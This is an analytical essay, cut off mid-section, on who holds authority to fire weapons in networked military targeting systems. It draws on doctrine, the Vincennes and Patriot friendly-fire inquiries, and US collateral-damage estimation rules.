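# Who May Fire: Human Authority over Lethal Weapons in Networked Military Decision-Support Systems

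## Authority, access and judgment: three senses of control over a weapon

Armed forces now do much of their targeting, the work of choosing what to attack and with what, through shared computer systems. Sensors on satellites, aircraft and the ground supply data. Software sorts the data, marks possible targets and may pair each with a weapon. People accept or reject these proposals on screen, and the order to fire can go out over the same network. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets, weapons or plans, but leaves the decision to a person. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, adopt a broad definition that covers any model-based procedures for processing data and judgments to assist decision-makers at different levels of the chain of command. It includes a simple formula for an aircraft's range based on fuel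 and speed, as well as programs that learn from large volumes of data. They also warn against taking the word "support" at face value, because such software can weaken a person's role in a decision as well as strengthen it.

According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the usual assumption about these systems is that humans remain the ultimate decision-makers on the use of force. This is hard to check because "a human decides" can refer to authority, access or judgment. Engagement authority is the right, attached to a named post, to order an attack on a particular target. Access, or user permission, is what the software lets an account see or do, whether or not the account's holder has the right to do it. Judgment means that somebody has weighed the case for and against the attack, with enough information and time to have reached the opposite decision.

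Official usage does not always distinguish authority from access. A paper on authorities from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describes authority, in its simplest form, as "the power to perform some act or take some action". That description applies about equally well to a general's right to order a strike and to the access a clerk gets from a working password.

A person can have some of these kinds of control without the others, as an invented example shows. A colonel runs a strike cell, a small staff that selects and orders attacks, and has the authority to attack enemy vehicles in her sector. She has studied a target and may lawfully order the attack, but her account has expired, so she has to tell the sergeant at the next desk to send the order. The sergeant's account can transmit fire orders to a rocket battery because an administrator copied his predecessor's settings. If he sends one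 on his own initiative, the battery will receive a correctly formatted order from a man with no authority to give it. An analyst in the same room has watched the target's road for six days and knows that a school bus uses it at noon. He understands the target better than anyone else there, but he can neither order the strike nor transmit it. When the colonel's account is restored, forty recommendations arrive within an hour, and she approves each one after a glance. She has both authority and access but exercises hardly any judgment. This case is the hardest to detect afterwards because the log will contain forty approvals by the right person.

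### Rank, post and delegation

Authority to fire depends more on an officer's post than on rank. Under the U.S. Army regulation *Army Command Policy* (2025), an officer commands by virtue of office and assignment, while grade and seniority only make an officer eligible to command, within limits set by law. A captain who commands an artillery battery may therefore order its guns to fire, within any limits her superiors have placed on that post, but a colonel visiting from a personnel office may not, although he outranks her.

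Rank still helps determine who can fill the post. The regulation reserves the job of garrison commander, the officer who runs a base's services, for lieutenant colonels and colonels. When a commander dies or is absent, command normally passes to the senior officer regularly assigned to the unit. The regulation also bars every civilian except the President from exercising command. Foreign officers serving with the Army may direct its units in operations if the President or the Secretary of Defense authorises it, but they may not command American soldiers. A contractor's engineer could therefore hold an administrator's account on a command network, with wider permissions than any officer using it, and still have no authority to give orders.

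An officer can command a unit without holding engagement authority over every target within its range. A battery commander, for example, may need a superior's approval to strike a particular building. In United States practice, how senior that superior must be has often depended on the expected harm to civilians.

A commander who delegates part of his or her authority to a subordinate remains responsible for how the subordinate uses it. Under the U.S. Army regulation, commanders may hold the subordinate responsible too, but they answer for everything their command does or fails to do. If a general delegates strike approval to a major, both are responsible for the strikes the major approves.

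The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives an example of such a chain for urgent targets. The joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, may delegate engagement authority to the air component commander. That officer may pass it to the director of the air operations center or to the chief of its combat operations division. When appropriate, the center may pass it on to an aircrew, with criteria the crew must meet before releasing a weapon. The doctrine advises placing authority with the command post that has the best information and direct communications with the weapon's operators. In the terms used here, that is an attempt to move authority to where judgment is possible. But for certain sensitive targets, authority may stay above the joint force commander.

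A Marine Corps Association (2025) article criticises the Marine Corps' framework for delegating authorities as slow and dependent on communications, which is a serious defect if an enemy can jam the link used to grant permission. One answer is mission command, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes as a philosophy in which leaders set the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trust subordinates to make local decisions. Many Western forces profess mission command but differ considerably in how far they practise it.

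### Rules of engagement and the exception for self-defence

A force's rules of engagement are the orders that state when, against whom and on whose approval it may attack. The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter for American military lawyers, lists political and operational purposes for them as well as a legal one. A government may therefore forbid an attack that the law of war permits, for example because it would widen the war or turn foreign opinion against the government. Lawyers help to draft the rules, but commanders are responsible for them.

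The Secretary of Defense approves the standing American rules, and commanders add supplemental measures for a particular theatre or mission. In 2020 the handbook still treated the 2005 edition of the standing rules as current. Measures reserved to the President, the Secretary or the head of a regional command mostly permit a weapon or tactic that is otherwise off limits, while those open to lower commanders only add restrictions. In the handbook's example, a task force commander limits unobserved indirect fire (shelling a place that nobody on one's own side can see) although his superiors have not. A subordinate under no such restriction may generally use any weapon he has, with reasonable force, without asking first. Much of what an officer may do thus depends on the absence of a prohibition, which is awkward to represent in software that grants permissions one at a time.

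The rules also define what justifies an attack. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American units may attack its members simply because they belong to it, unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. Without that declaration, a unit may attack only in response to a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent.

Self-defence is the standing exception to all this. No supplemental measure can take away a unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit and other American forces nearby. The commander may, however, limit an individual soldier's right to self-defence. Defending foreign forces or foreign nationals requires authorisation from the President or the Secretary of Defense. Personnel at any level may determine that an attack on them is imminent, and in the Operational Law Handbook "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.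 According to the handbook, the line between defending a unit and pursuing its mission is not always clear. A unit might need a general's approval to strike a truck as a planned target, but only its own commander's approval to fire on the same truck as a threat.

### The kill chain and the human's place in it

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to checking the result of the attack. In American doctrine, it has six steps. Operators *find* a possible target, *fix* it by focusing sensors on it to establish what it is and exactly where it is, and *track* it by keeping it in view. In the *target* step, the staff check it against the rules and the lists of protected places, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and obtain approval. *Engage* is the order and the attack, and *assess* is checking the results. The steps can overlap or run in parallel,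 and an armed drone that finds its own target may go through most of them alone, with a much shorter approval process.

Positive identification, the required degree of certainty that an object or person is a lawful target, belongs to the second step. The definition in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on joint targeting, covers only the means of identification, such as visual recognition, electronic signals and transponders that distinguish friend from foe. It does not specify how much certainty is required, and U.S. Air Force doctrine leaves that to the rules of engagement.

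Writers on military software commonly describe a person's role in relation to this chain, or "loop". A human is *in* the loop when the system cannot attack until a person approves. A human is *on* the loop when the system will attack unless a person who is watching stops it. A human is *out* of the loop when the system attacks and nobody can intervene. The most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon, which Hepworth and colleagues take from a 2023 US Department of Defense directive, covers systems that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A decision-support system is designed to keep its user in the loop.

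These terms are useful, but they specify only where in a sequence a human acts. They do not establish whether the person had the authority to act or weighed anything before doing so. The colonel with forty recommendations counts as in the loop for all forty, even if he or she weighs none of them. A system can also affect an attack without recommending it. Hepworth and colleagues point out that software which only assembles sensor data into a common picture for commanders still influences how they think, and so possibly what they decide.

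### One planned air strike

The example is a hypothetical strike on a warehouse outside a port town, where an enemy is believed to store rocket motors. It uses American military roles and procedures. Staff have days to plan the attack, so the example shows the system under favourable conditions.

An intelligence analyst first studies a building through satellite images, intercepted calls and the movements of lorries. Software such as the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, can now sort some of this evidence. The analyst decides whether the evidence supports calling the building a rocket store. If it does not, he can decline to put the building forward as a target, and if the building turns out to be a clinic, he can propose it for the no-strike list. He cannot order an attack, or prevent one if his superiors find other evidence more convincing.

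The file goes to a targeting officer on the staff of one of the force's components, such as its air or land forces. She knows what the analyst wrote, but probably not what he doubted and left out. She matches weapons to aimpoints and normally ranks several options by effectiveness. Each option must include a collateral damage estimate, which uses a set method to forecast the civilian harm the strike would cause. She can drop an option or recommend against nominating the warehouse at all. Her component's nomination is a request that others must approve.

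A legal adviser reads the same file alongside the rules of engagement. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, this officer advises the commander and staff on the law of war and on how to interpret and comply with the rules. The adviser can refuse to call the strike lawful, and few commanders would lightly go ahead after that, but the adviser has no veto and the commander still decides.

The approving commander is the joint force commander or a delegate. Under doctrine, the commander can approve the draft target list, reject it, or approve it with changes. Staff normally present the list with a summary of the accompanying plan. The warehouse may appear as one line among many, with a damage estimate attached. The commander knows the purpose of the campaign and how much risk his government will accept, and he has to judge whether the expected civilian harm is out of proportion to the military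 gain. He takes it on trust that the lorries carried rocket motors. This was so before anyone added machine learning to the process, so it is a fair baseline for judging the newer systems.

After approval, the component issues its tasking orders and a squadron plans the flight. On the day of the strike, the staff confirm that the earlier decisions still hold, and they can change or cancel the mission. Suppose a surveillance aircraft detects buses parked against the warehouse wall an hour before the attack. The controller, who directs the strike aircraft from the operations center, a radar plane or the ground, now knows something the commander did not. He can report the buses up the chain of command and hold the aircraft while he waits. Where the rules require his clearance before weapons release, he can withhold it, though such clearance is more typical for targets that were not in the orders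 at take-off. He has no authority to substitute the fuel depot next door unless someone has delegated that authority to him.

The pilot comes last and has coordinates, a weapon, a time and whatever her own sensors display. Her view of the building is the most recent, but she knows almost none of the reasons for attacking it. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, aircrews and the staffs above them share responsibility for complying with the rules of engagement, so she must keep the weapon on the aircraft if she cannot meet a condition for release. The law of war also requires her to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. She can see buses from the cockpit, but she cannot tell that the analyst misread a shipment of pump parts.

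No one in this sequence has all the relevant knowledge, and the arrangement works to the extent that people pass on doubts as readily as approvals. That takes time, which staffs do not have in an urgent strike. The U.S. Air Force doctrine notes that staffs may have only minutes to complete the targeting steps for a fleeting target, and it advises them to perform those steps simultaneously.

In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, published a fictional scenario in which an Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2:47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours building the file, and the commander has never met any of its members. He has ninety seconds to decide whether to authorise the strike, and his legal officer has thirty of them to give advice. The commander asks whether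 they are working to the ally's standard or their own, checks one point with the ally's cell by radio, and authorises the strike. The scenario is not evidence of how often this happens, but the writer writes as someone who has "been in the room" and reminds readers that they can say no. The commander would have the authority to refuse, but little to base a refusal on beyond thirty seconds of legal advice and the answer to one question.

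## Launch locks and automated air defence, 1960s to 2005

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of hardware that enforces authority. In the late 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, some of them guarded by only a few American soldiers. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for them. These are coded locks built into the weapons, which cannot be armed without the right code. Senior authorities keep the codes and release them only with a valid order, so the soldiers who look after a weapon cannot use it on their own.

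Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule is an early form of separation of duties, under which no one person may complete every step of a critical action.

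Every such safeguard against unauthorised use makes authorised use less certain. Suppose, hypothetically, that one officer in a hundred would turn a key without a valid order, and one in a hundred would fail to turn it when given one. Requiring two officers to agree cuts the risk of an unauthorised launch from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but raises the risk that a valid order fails from 1 per cent to almost 2 per cent. The gain in safety depends on the officers acting independently, because the second key adds no protection if one officer simply copies the other. For decades, the US Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles because a submarine might be unable to receive a code in wartime. It relied instead on requiring several crew members to act together.

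In a nuclear launch, codes and keys establish that the order is genuine, and other people have already chosen the target. The air defence crew of a warship or missile battery, however, must find out for itself what is approaching, often within minutes, so commanders have to place engagement authority close to the weapon.

### Aegis and the captain's key

Aegis is the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. Its radar follows many objects at once, and its computers give each one a track number, combine the radar data with other reports and share the result with nearby ships over a data link. The crew works from this shared picture in the combat information centre. Large screens show the captain where each track is, and an operator can select a track at a console to read its course, speed and altitude. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff,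 stressed in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment.

Crews can run Aegis with more or less human involvement, though published accounts name the modes differently. In manual operation, the crew directs each engagement. In semi-automatic operation, the computer prepares an engagement and a person approves it. In automatic operation, the system fires at any track that meets criteria the crew has entered in advance, unless somebody stops it, so the crew is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". One ship can mix these settings. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes had one of its close-in guns, a last defence against missiles, in automatic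 mode with a "hold fire" command blocking it. Firing the ship's long-range missiles that day took a sequence of human actions.

In his standing orders, Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, reserved the authority to release weapons for himself and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting from the combat information centre. He expressly withheld it from the officer coordinating air defence for the wider force. To launch a missile, an air warfare coordinator had to assign the target and choose a weapon at his console. A missile system supervisor had to request a fire-control radar, which illuminates the target so that the missile can home on it, and press a button to authorise firing, and the captain had to turn a key.

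The ship's data tapes show that, under stress, the supervisor pressed his request button more than twenty times without success because the coordinator had not completed his part of the sequence. The coordinator pressed "engage" four times while his console displayed a prompt to select a weapon, and found the correct button three seconds after the captain had turned the key. The separation of duties held, in that nobody could complete the launch alone or skip a step, but no step required anyone to check what the target was.

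### Iran Air 655

The Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz that morning, fighting Iranian gunboats alongside the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late, at about 06:47 Greenwich time, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military and civilian aircraft shared. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed it, and all 290 people aboard died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had the ship's tapes analysed and compared them with the crew's testimony. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provided some corroboration.

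| | What the ship's data recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | One code throughout, of a type that civil and military aircraft both use | A military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | A continuous climb, to 13,500 feet at impact | A descent in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision |
| Speed | Roughly 370 to 385 knots in the final minute or so | Increasing; one operator recalled 445 knots |
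| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre line | Off the usual route and apparently moving into an attack position |

The crew seems to have mistaken the airliner for a fighter because a sensor was set to the wrong place. In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, an aircraft's transponder answers radio queries with a code. The ship's identification supervisor sent his query through a panel that received replies from a chosen distance. He selected the airliner on his display as it left Bandar Abbas, but the chosen distance did not move with the aircraft, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. According to Fogarty's analysis, the panel could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The supervisor announced an F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another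 operator added that label to the track on the large screen, so the error entered the picture that everyone else was using.

The screen could not show altitude in real time. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read the figure at a console or rely on somebody who had. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his principal air warfare adviser, who relied on an operator who was calling out, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. The adviser had the correct figure on his own console but did not check it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, criticised him for this in his endorsement.

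No one has fully explained the altitude reports. Fogarty thought the operator might have confused range, which was falling, with altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested that people who already believed an F-14 was attacking may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently. Several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed only as it fell towards the sea after the missiles hit it.

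One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said the track was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Operators on the Sides judged the same track to be an Iranian civilian flight and recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides, who was by then under Rogers's tactical control, judged the aircraft no threat to his own ship. The Sides was 18 miles away, and the inquiry's timeline shows no sign that its crew's better judgment reached Rogers, who held the firing key.

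At about 06:51, the crew of the Vincennes radioed the commander of the Joint Task Force Middle East that an Iranian F-14 was approaching, and asked whether he agreed with their plan to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. He could not verify that it was an F-14, because the tactical data link receiver on his flagship was not working and his staff kept commercial flight schedules in a different office from the room where he was following the battle. His approval was therefore a formal check that added no information about the target.

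The warnings did not help much either. The ship sent some of them on a military distress frequency and others on the international civilian one. Fogarty thought the standard wording did not make clear to a pilot which aircraft the ship was addressing, and that the crew of Flight 655 were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian frequency. Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing, partly because he had detected no radar emissions from it. He turned the key at 06:54:05, when the aircraft was about 12 miles away, and the first missile left the ship 17 seconds later.

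False information continued to go up the chain of command after the shooting. The Vincennes reported that it had brought down an F-14, and the task force commander passed on a confirmed kill. In a later message he called the aircraft a "probable F-14" and noted that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. Nine hours after the shooting, the ship's own report still described the target as descending at 7,800 feet. In a statement that day, before the Pentagon's investigation began, President Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" and said the airliner had failed to heed repeated warnings (Reagan Library, 1988).

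### Authority to fire on a mistaken belief

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly, given what he had been told. Those rules required positive identification before a ship declared an aircraft hostile and attacked it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. The decision to fire depended on this exception, because nobody had identified Flight 655 with the certainty that the general rule required. A supposed fighter that was closing, descending and ignoring warnings appeared to show hostile intent. On-scene commanders could declare a force hostile when there was no time to consult, so Rogers had authority even without the task force commander's agreement.

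The starting assumption also worked against the airliner. Task force directives required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe used this rule to play down the errors on board, arguing that even without the mistaken F-14 report, the track would have remained a possible hostile and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, he said at a press conference that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. That standard requires an airliner to show that it is not a threat, even though its crew may not know that anyone has asked them to.

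Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crowe thought they probably did not settle the decision, since an attacker could still have reached the ship from 13,000 feet. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crist's reading seems to fit Fogarty's findings better. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from the ship's computers, and he singled out altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft near a coast has no hostile intent. Still, Rogers had under a minute for his final decision, his ship's guns were firing and he had no visual contact with the aircraft, so he might have launched even with correct data.

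The chain of authority seems to have held. The right person gave the order, a superior concurred, the interlocks worked and the rules allowed it. But the checks on the decision were not fully independent. Before entering the Gulf, Rogers had moved his most trusted air warfare officer to a seat beside him as an adviser, where the officer also handled radio reports to the task force. An inexperienced officer took over the coordinator's console. Crist found that this change removed a double check on information from the air defence operators, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen it. By the time the key turned, the coordinator, the adviser, the captain and the task force commander had all acted on largely the same reports.

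Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, to make the IFF panel's listening distance follow a selected track, and to train crews among realistic civilian traffic. He also told the Vincennes to strengthen the coordinator's position and to stop using its air warfare adviser as a radio operator. Crist promised to correct the directive on tracks from Iran. Crowe added that the displays should separate crucial information from the rest, and that a captain should not have to shift his attention between screens to find it. The Navy later started a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, probably the inquiry's most lasting effect.

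Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by any American, and he assigned part of the responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. In one released copy of the US Department of Defense report, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also directed Crist to withdraw an administrative censure of a person whose name is redacted. These judgments should be treated with some caution because they came from within the chain of command whose conduct was in question. The findings on altitude and transponder codes are more reliable because they rest on recorded data that contradicted the crew's account.

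### Patriot and the battery that loses its link

The US Army's Patriot system fires ground-based missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its basic unit is the battery, which has a radar, up to eight launchers and an engagement control station. The station is a truck-mounted shelter and the only part of the firing equipment that people occupy during a battle. A tactical control officer runs the engagement there with an assistant. Several batteries form a battalion, which has its own control shelter. A tactical director and an assistant work there, and they can see the status of all the batteries and direct their fire. The US Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) lists tactical directors, tactical control officers and their commanders among its main readers.

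Higher command uses weapons control orders to limit when air defence crews may fire at aircraft. Under *weapons hold*, a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire at aircraft positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly, including one that nobody has managed to identify.

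Air defence doctrine also separates engagement authority from identification authority, the right to decide officially whether a track is friendly or hostile. A headquarters can keep the power to identify and let batteries attack whatever it declares hostile, or it can let a battery identify aircraft but require it to ask before firing. Both arrangements require two levels of command to take part. If one crew holds both powers, a single misidentification can lead directly to a launch.

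The battalion's control over a battery depends on its communications as well as its orders. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must approve each engagement. Under decentralised control, the battery may fire within its rules, and the headquarters intervenes only to stop it. A battery cut off from its battalion and neighbouring units has to operate autonomously, on its last orders and standing rules. It keeps its right to defend itself, but no superior can forbid a shot, and it no longer has the wider air picture that might show the shot to be a mistake.

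Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must start each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the computer launches at targets that meet its criteria unless the crew intervenes. Designers had good reason to include the automatic mode, since a ballistic missile can arrive within minutes of detection and several may arrive together. The mode suits a sky with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft.

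### The Tornado and the F/A-18

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. It estimated that the more than 60 American and allied batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even a very rare error is likely to occur. If batteries mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, two million observations would produce about two such errors.

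Patriot's task in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar signals. Under these rules, weapons control orders of any kind posed little danger to a friendly aircraft unless a crew's display showed it as a missile, in which case the crew had authority to fire at it.

This happened late on 22 March to a British Tornado, serial number ZG710, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading towards them. They queried its IFF and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. The inquiry found that the Patriot crew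 had complied with their self-defence rules. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament the same and added that no single cause was to blame.

Most of the many causes the inquiry listed concern information. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, instead of just the ones Iraq was thought to have, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, and certain power failures might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. An encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. The battery could also have queried an unencrypted code that coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

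The battery was autonomous because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It had no direct data link and could reach its battalion only by radio through a nearby battery. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, this may have made it harder to obtain the missing codes. The inquiry thought the crew would probably have done better with a view of the wider air operation. The crew were fully trained, but their training focused on recognising generic threats and reacting quickly, and gave less attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

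An American air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's Patriot units. Liaison staff connected the two headquarters. That night, this formal chain of command had little influence over a crew who believed they had a minute to save themselves. Requiring battalion approval would have involved the same trade-off that nuclear planners faced, with far less time to resolve it. The rule might have saved the Tornado if the link had worked and the battalion had recognised the aircraft, but without a working link it could have left the crew defenceless against a real missile.

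On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board recorded that in one of the two shootdowns a battery had classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile. That aircraft must have been the F/A-18, since the Tornado had appeared as an anti-radiation missile. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not separately explain who authorised the shot, so it is hard to judge whether a different distribution of authority would have saved White. In another incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar, believing it belonged to the enemy. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the battery had been mistakenly tracking his aircraft.

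The board found three broad shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that the military had never found the will to fix it. The American air defence systems shared and matched their tracks much less well than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, operators worked under a largely automatic protocol and had learned to trust the software, an arrangement poorly suited to the conditions. Later experiments have tested how far people show automation bias, the tendency to accept machine recommendations without enough checking.

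The British inquiry made twelve recommendations, including research into IFF failures and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The head of RAF Strike Command added that each aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that every type of IFF failure should trigger a cockpit warning. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said that work on the recommendations was under way. These are practical improvements to how aircraft are identified, but they do not change a battery's right to fire in self-defence, which came under American rules that Britain could not have rewritten.

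The American board wanted to repair IFF and create safe return corridors for aircraft. It also called for new software, displays and training that would give Patriot operators more oversight and control. It expected many of the lessons to be applied in MEADS, a successor with better connections to other air defences that was to replace Patriot gradually by about 2015. The Pentagon decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS, though the Army continued to modify Patriot.

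Giving operators more control is a sensible response to the Patriot errors of 2003, but the crew of the Vincennes had full control of their weapon and still disregarded correct data from the ship's system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification from theirs. Another human decision would have helped in either case only if the person making it had looked at evidence the others had not already relied on, such as the altitude read-out on the cruiser or the battalion's air picture in Kuwait. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide and no data link has very little of that evidence, whatever controls the software gives it.

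## United States strike approval by rank, 2001 to 2021

In American practice, the damage estimate for a target has often determined how senior the approving commander must be. A colonel might be able to approve a strike expected to harm two civilians but have to send one expected to harm twelve to a general. This reserves the hardest decisions for officers with wider responsibilities, but it makes the choice of officer depend on a staff analyst's forecast.

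### Estimating civilian harm, level by level

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air forces used a computer model to find the weapon, fuze, angle of attack and time of day that would best destroy a target with the fewest civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch. The fullest public account of the later method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that binds all the services. The method has five levels of analysis, as it did in the 2009 edition. The military still teaches it, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) course syllabus includes its casualty worksheet and reference tables.

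An analyst draws a circle around the target to mark the area where a given weapon, after an allowance for aiming error, poses more risk to civilians than planners will accept. The analyst then looks for homes, schools, markets and other civilian places inside the circle. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which usually permits a smaller radius in return for tighter limits on how to attack.

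| Level | Weapon the analyst assumes | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory | Attack with any of them |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | Attack with guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead, with its fuze and means of delivery | Attack with that weapon or, if guided, one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | For bombs, a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | Attack with that weapon, normally with a delayed fuze |
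| 5 | The weapon chosen earlier, with a forecast of casualties | Attack, sometimes only by day or only by night |

At Level 1, the analyst first confirms that someone else has positively identified the target, and must stop if nobody has. The analyst also confirms that the rules of engagement allow the attack, and checks whether civilians use the site and whether hitting it could release chemicals or cause a flood. If the available images are more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk.

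In the first three levels, acceptable risk means a less than 10 per cent chance of serious wounds to a person standing unprotected in the open. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and sets the limit at less than 1 per cent structural damage to their buildings. Some targets need a level 5 analysis regardless of the radius, including any that serve both military and civilian purposes and any where the enemy is holding human shields.

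At level 5, the analyst forecasts casualties for each affected building or open space with a short formula:

expected casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For a building, the area includes every floor. Unless the staff have better information, they take the number of people from regional tables of typical crowding by building type and time of day. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. It is 1 for people outdoors and for people in a neighbouring building that reaches into the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for people in a neighbouring building that reaches only the outer half. The analyst adds the results and rounds up to a whole number.

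The 2015 instruction acknowledges that the method is rough. The method leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody could predict, weapons that malfunction, and explosions of ammunition or fuel stored at the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts never to present the result as "a precise 'casualty count'".

### The casualty threshold

Under the 2015 procedure, the rank needed to approve a strike depended on whether the casualty forecast exceeded the *noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value*, a number set for each operation in its rules of engagement. The Secretary of Defense or the President normally set the number, but a regional commander could do so if they had not. If the forecast was at or below the cutoff for at least one time of day, the estimate counted as low and the commander could attack at that time. If it exceeded the cutoff at every time of day, the target was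 rated "5 High", and only the Secretary or the President could approve the attack unless they had delegated that power.

Sources differ on the cutoff for Iraq in 2003. According to Human Rights Watch, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally approve any target where more than 30 civilian casualties were estimated. *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009), an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites the New York Times for a threshold of 50 deaths and adds that Rumsfeld approved more than 50 such strikes. The writer may have confused the number of strikes with the threshold. Thirty seems the safer figure, though it too is only reported.

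A cutoff is an administrative limit and does not replace the legal test of whether the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. One expected death could be excessive if the target is a parked lorry of little value, while a strike above the cutoff might be lawful if it would stop a major attack. An officer whose forecast falls below the cutoff must still apply the legal test. Staff could easily come to treat the cutoff as the test itself, because comparing two numbers is much easier than weighing lives against military advantage.

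The Pentagon eliminated cutoff values in the next edition of the instruction, a change it described as a lesson of recent operations, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, objected that a cutoff forces commanders to discuss, before a campaign begins, how much civilian harm is acceptable. Her point holds even if the cutoff is arbitrary, because someone senior has to choose it and can later be asked why.

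### One changed input

Suppose a colonel in a strike cell may approve attacks estimated to cause up to five civilian casualties, and a general decides on any with a higher estimate. These limits and the figures below are invented, but the arithmetic follows the 2015 method.

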